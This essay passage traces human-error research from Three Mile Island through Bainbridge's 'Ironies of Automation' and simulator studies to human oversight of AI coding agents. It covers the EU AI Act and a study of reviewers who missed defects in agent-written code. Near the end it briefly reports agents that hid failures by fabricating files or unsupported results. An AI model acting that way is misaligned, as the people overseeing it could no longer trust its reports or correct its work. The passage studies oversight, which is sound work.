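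This view suggests more possible remedies. A sensor on the valve would have corrected the operators' picture at Three Mile Island, but so might a display that tracked the pipe's temperature over time, or a crew member assigned to question the current diagnosis. This view also makes it harder to decide where to stop looking for causes, the problem Rasmussen had raised, because almost anything in a control room or the organization behind it can count as a contributing factor.

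### Judging the crew afterwards

Anyone who reads about the accident knows from the start that the valve was open, so the 285°F reading stands out in a way it did not for Zewe. Psychologists had demonstrated before 1979 that people show hindsight bias, the tendency to exaggerate how well people could have foreseen an outcome that is now known.

In experiments published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff described a historical event to participants and told some of them how it had ended. Different groups heard different endings. He then asked everyone to estimate how likely each ending had been, and told the informed groups to answer as if they did not know the ending. Woods and Cook explain in *Perspectives on Human Error* that people still rated the ending they had heard as more likely than uninformed participants did. Later experiments showed that people also misremember what they had expected.

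Experts also show a related tendency, outcome bias, which is judging a decision by how it turned out. In 1991, Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked anesthesiologists to assess the care in case descriptions that were identical except for the outcome. The anesthesiologists rated the care as substandard when the patient had done badly and as acceptable when the patient had not. Warning people about hindsight bias has little effect. Asking them to explain how each of the other outcomes could have happened works better.

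Woods and colleagues also recommend checking what similar practitioners did or would do in the same situation. The earlier crew that also turned off the emergency cooling is an unusually good comparison for Three Mile Island, but is less useful for judging the two hours that followed.

Woods and his colleagues went further and argued from this evidence that "human error" is a judgment people make afterwards, not a distinct type of behavior. The same habits of thought usually lead to good performance and occasionally to an accident, and people rarely apply the label unless something has gone badly. If this is right, surveys that attribute about three-quarters of incidents to human error reflect how investigators assign causes as much as how operators behave.

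Even without a bad outcome, it can be difficult to say what counts as an error. In a flight simulator study, Sarter and Woods planned a chain of faults that would lead to the loss of an engine, starting with an underfilled fuel tank with a broken gauge. One flight engineer heard about the gauge and departed from the standard way of managing fuel, in case other problems came up. None of the planned trouble then occurred, and he did better than the crews that followed standard practice. Woods and colleagues concluded that anyone who calls an action an error should state the standard they are using.

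People responsible for preventing accidents still have to classify unsafe acts. A regulator estimating a plant's risk needs to know which actions are likely to go wrong, and a designer choosing between a clearer panel and a better procedure needs to know how they are likely to go wrong. Hanauer's eight errors would be of little use to either if they were all simply labeled "judgments made in hindsight." Woods and Cook concede much of this. They say that researchers are very poor at predicting when errors will happen or how many there will be, but often good at predicting which kinds people will make.

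Fixation is itself a kind of error, and an analyst can identify it only by knowing the diagnosis the crew should have reached. Woods and his colleagues recognized this danger of hindsight bias. Their argument is strongest against treating "human error" as a single category and as the end of an investigation. It is much weaker against classifying errors at all, since their own work relies on doing so. Roth and colleagues took a useful middle course by giving risk analysts a checklist of the features that make a situation hard to diagnose. Analysts can use it before an accident as well as after one.

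### Fundamental surprise

Hindsight also affects what an industry learns from an accident. The Israeli researcher Zvi Lanir distinguished between situational surprises, which people can handle with what they already know, and fundamental surprises, which show that their basic beliefs were wrong. He illustrated the difference with an apocryphal story about Noah Webster, the dictionary maker, who came home early to find his wife in the arms of a servant. She said he had surprised her, and he replied that she had astonished him. She would not have been surprised if she had known when he would be home, but no single fact like that could have prepared him.

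In 1988 the National Academies panel described Three Mile Island as a fundamental surprise, comparable to Pearl Harbor or the launch of Sputnik. Woods and colleagues later explained which belief the accident had overturned. The industry had thought of nuclear power as a purely technical system whose problems had engineering solutions. It had not considered that a series of small faults might combine with people's mistaken judgments about them.

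The panel credited the industry with the first stage of learning, recognizing how much safety depended on the crew. But it thought the industry and the NRC had then begun to treat the accident as a situational surprise and apply "purely technical solutions to human problems." Better displays improve the interface between operator and machine, but the panel pointed out that a crew's ability to read them in an emergency also depends on fatigue, shift schedules and morale. It added that operators who know maintenance is poor will not trust their instruments. The panel wanted research on management and regulation as well as on control rooms.

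This criticism is somewhat too harsh. The improvements in training were not purely technical, and by 1983 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations was collecting reports of significant events from across the industry, which should have made it harder for a warning like the Babcock & Wilcox memorandum to go unheeded. But some evidence supported the panel. In 1985 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio came close to a serious accident when about ten equipment failures combined with several human errors, the same pattern that had seemed so surprising at Three Mile Island six years earlier.

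Woods and colleagues thought the label "human error" made this narrow kind of learning more likely. An organization that blames an accident on its operators can discipline or retrain them and otherwise carry on as before. It may also decide that people are the unreliable part of the system and give more of their work to machines.

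## What automation leaves people to do: Bainbridge and the oversight of AI

Machines that take over people's work still need people to watch them and to step in when they fail. Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), then at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation makes both jobs harder. She defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. Her main example was that the more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on its operator.

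### What the paper owes to the accident

*Ironies of Automation* never names Three Mile Island. Its strongest link to the accident is indirect, through the Roskilde symposium, which supplied nine of its thirty references. Bainbridge mentions a pressurized water reactor, the type used at Three Mile Island, only once, as an example of a process that can fail within seconds, too fast for anyone to respond. Such a failure is closer to the sudden pipe breaks that regulators had prepared for than to the slow leak of March 1979.

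Barry Strauch, a retired investigator at the US National Transportation Safety Board, sees a stronger connection. In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), he notes that Bainbridge's paper and Rasmussen's best-known one appeared in the same year, and writes that the timing "is not accidental." After the accident, he says, managers, designers and regulators called for removing operators from such systems, and Bainbridge and Rasmussen both explained why this would make things worse.

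This account plausibly explains why engineers wanted to read such a paper in 1983, but it explains less about where the ideas came from. Bainbridge could have written nearly all of *Ironies of Automation* even if the accident had not happened. Strauch himself thinks Rasmussen influenced her most, and most of Rasmussen's theory is older than the accident. Strauch also describes a series of aircraft accidents in the late 1970s that led Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry to raise several of the same concerns about cockpits in 1980. Bainbridge cites Wiener and Curry, a 1974 book on process operators, and vigilance experiments from 1950. She opens with a 1975 paper that had already called it a paradox that highly automated systems still need people.

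### The argument

Designers often regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system. Bainbridge pointed out that designers make errors too, and that they can automate only what they know how to automate. This leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks, whether or not people do them well. Mostly, the operator monitors the automatic system and takes over when it goes wrong.

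Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. An experienced operator who has only been monitoring may perform like a novice again, and may be unable to tell whether an odd response from the plant indicates a fault or their own clumsy control. Knowledge of how the plant works fades too, because people easily recall only what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

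An operator who takes over also needs to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

Monitoring is harder than it looks. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm is therefore needed to detect problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

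Checking the machine's decisions is harder still, and Bainbridge called it "an impossible task." A computer can decide faster than a person, consider more factors and apply more exact criteria, so nobody can confirm in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable, but has no sound basis for doing so if the designers chose a computer because human judgment wasn't good enough.

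Three Mile Island fits only part of this argument. The automatic safety systems worked until the crew cut back the emergency pumps, so anyone who wanted to remove operators from control rooms could cite the accident as evidence. The crew also had not lost the skill they needed, because nobody had taught them to recognize a leak at the top of the pressurizer.

Bainbridge's remarks on training fit the accident better. She pointed out that procedures cannot cover every possibility, so operators have to fill the gaps. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then "put them in the system to provide intelligence." Faust was in this position, still trying to work out which procedure to use.

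### Remedies, and what is wrong with them

Bainbridge did not want plants to return to manual control. She considered ways of helping the operator and found a difficulty with each.

| Remedy | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Add alarms, and if necessary alarms on the alarms | A mass of flashing red lights confuses people |
| Display the value each reading should have | Operators will not watch the display if the automation rarely fails, and a computer that knows the right values could do the checking itself |
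| Shut the process down automatically | Some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, cannot simply stop |
| Let operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift | Some plants will find this laughable and have to rely on simulators |
| Train operators on simulators | Nobody can simulate an unknown fault |
| Make the computer decide by methods, and at a speed, that people can follow | This may not be the most efficient way to run the process |
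| Have the computer advise the operator | People react more slowly when following advice, and get no practice at thinking for themselves |

Three Mile Island shows a further limit of automatic shutdown, since the core still needed cooling afterwards.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is beyond control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Since no simulator can cover unknown faults, she recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

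Manufacturers have an incentive to limit training. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's argument to training, procedures and design, and gives the Boeing 737 MAX as an example. Boeing insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no extra training to fly the MAX. In two fatal accidents, software that the pilots did not know existed forced the aircraft into a dive.

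### What the experiments found

In *The Internal Model*, Kessel and Wickens tested whether people notice a fault sooner when they are in control. They had male students at the University of Illinois either keep a cursor on a moving target or watch an autopilot do it. Occasionally the computer changed how the cursor responded to the controls, and the students pulled a trigger when they noticed. Those in control detected the changes faster and more accurately.

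After three days, some of the students switched roles. Those who had controlled the system monitored it better than students who were new to it. A comparison group that monitored for all six days gained nothing from the first three. Students who moved from monitoring to controlling had a small advantage over beginners, but it disappeared by the second day of testing. The published version, *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (1982), gives the number of subjects as 18.

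The results support Bainbridge's claim that people come to know a process by controlling it. They don't show how fast that knowledge fades or test vigilance, because changes occurred about twice a minute. In an earlier experiment with five subjects, Wickens and Kessel had attributed the controllers' advantage to what they felt through their hands, which a crew reading gauges can't rely on. Bainbridge also cited a mixed result from Roskilde, in which people performed better with manual control on a simple task but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator.

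Better evidence on fading skill comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

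Bainbridge's account predicts a decline like this, though perhaps not so quickly. But the study was observational, and a change in the patients or the workload between the two periods could explain some of the difference. It also cannot show whether the doctors had lost skill or had grown used to help and were looking less carefully.

The main evidence against the argument comes from simulated nuclear control rooms. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but left people less aware of what was happening and made them perform worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, objected that only four of the 18 studies included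 anyone other than students.

In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning reanalyzed data from professionals in four simulator studies. In one, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power while the operators dealt with system failures. The researchers looked for moments when operators had lost track of the plant and asked experts to examine 17 probable cases. They concluded that performance had not dropped as expected.

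*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a study in which licensed crews carried out procedures with different amounts of computer assistance. Crews with more automation were more aware of the situation, and the researchers found none of the expected effects on workload or on how crews handled failures.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study had tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant's pressure relief system would not close, but the computer assisting the crew kept working. They also criticized the measure of awareness, which asked operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They added that the study may have been too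 small to detect real effects, and that the operators' own ratings suggested the trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning answered these criticisms in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their conclusion.

Wickens and colleagues are right that the experiment did not test what happens when automation fails. But the crew at Three Mile Island also faced a valve that would not close, and the simulator results give some reason to think that working automation would help with such a fault. Bainbridge warned mostly about automation breaking down or being used in situations its designers did not foresee. Few studies have tested that warning with professionals in realistic conditions.

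One of her remedies, automation that people can follow, has produced mixed results. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) found that showing operators what the automation was doing helped when it controlled individual components. They did not find the same benefit when it carried out procedures, which is closer to what AI agents do.

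### Overseeing AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out a series of steps, such as editing files or running code, with little human direction. The usual safeguard is to have a person review or approve its work.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. According to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs and override them. They must also guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without adequate checking. Baum and Laux, in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), read the article as requiring people who are prepared and able to intervene effectively. Bainbridge thought automation undermines that preparation and ability. These duties do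 not apply yet, because an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer." People who delegate work to agents get less practice at it and become worse at judging it. Agents also produce more plans, commands and explanations than anyone can read, and they ask for approval so often that users stop paying attention. Developers may then train agents on those approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward fluent writing whether or not the work is sound.

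The evidence for lasting damage is weaker than the slogan suggests. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own accounts and on early findings, such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. More direct evidence shows that people review agents' work badly in the first place.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an AI agent to write the code. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. One billing program, for example, ignored refunds. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. In 79 percent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

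In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond what the task required, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. In five of those they did not see what the evidence meant, a mistake similar to the one the Three Mile Island crew made with the relief valve's light.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task in which the checks had failed. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. That second group had only six people, so the difference may be partly chance. The experiment did not measure long-term loss of skill. Participants improved between rounds, fixing 28 percent of hidden defects in the first and 51 percent in the second, after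 seeing their first results.

Some of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues recommend, such as regular practice without AI, resemble Bainbridge's. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to test whether reviewers catch them. Bainbridge thought that making a computer fail more often on purpose would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting it, but slightly less trust would probably help reviewers as confident as those in the experiment.

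### Where the control-room comparison fails

Operators cannot pause a reactor while they think, but people can pause much of an agent's work. Baum and Laux call a person a gate if nothing happens without their approval, and a switch if they can interrupt a process that otherwise runs by itself. The crew at Three Mile Island were a switch, because the emergency pumps would have kept running if nobody had touched them. A programmer who must approve an agent's changes is a gate. The half-hour limit on watching a quiet display matters less for a gate, where the bigger danger is hurried approval. In the programming experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

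A reactor also obeys known physical laws, so the crew could have worked out from two readings that the water was boiling. A long document or a complicated program is harder to check because there is often no single correct answer. And while Bainbridge worried about operators losing their skills, some people who use agents never had them. Beginners in the experiment fixed 17 percent of the hidden defects, while advanced programmers fixed 57 percent.

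Agents can also misreport their own work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by fabricating files or giving unsupported results. The misleading light at Three Mile Island at least had a fixed flaw, which an engineer could have found and corrected.

The crew at Three Mile Island overrode an automatic system that was responding correctly. Discussions of AI oversight can easily overlook that the power to override a machine is useful only if people know when to use it.

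Some agents act too fast for a person to approve each action or shut them off in time. Baum and Laux suggest that people can instead set limits in advance on what a system may do, and revise them after seeing how it behaves. These limits work only for dangers that somebody has thought of. Bainbridge was similarly strict about processes that can fail within seconds. She wrote that they need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build them if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.
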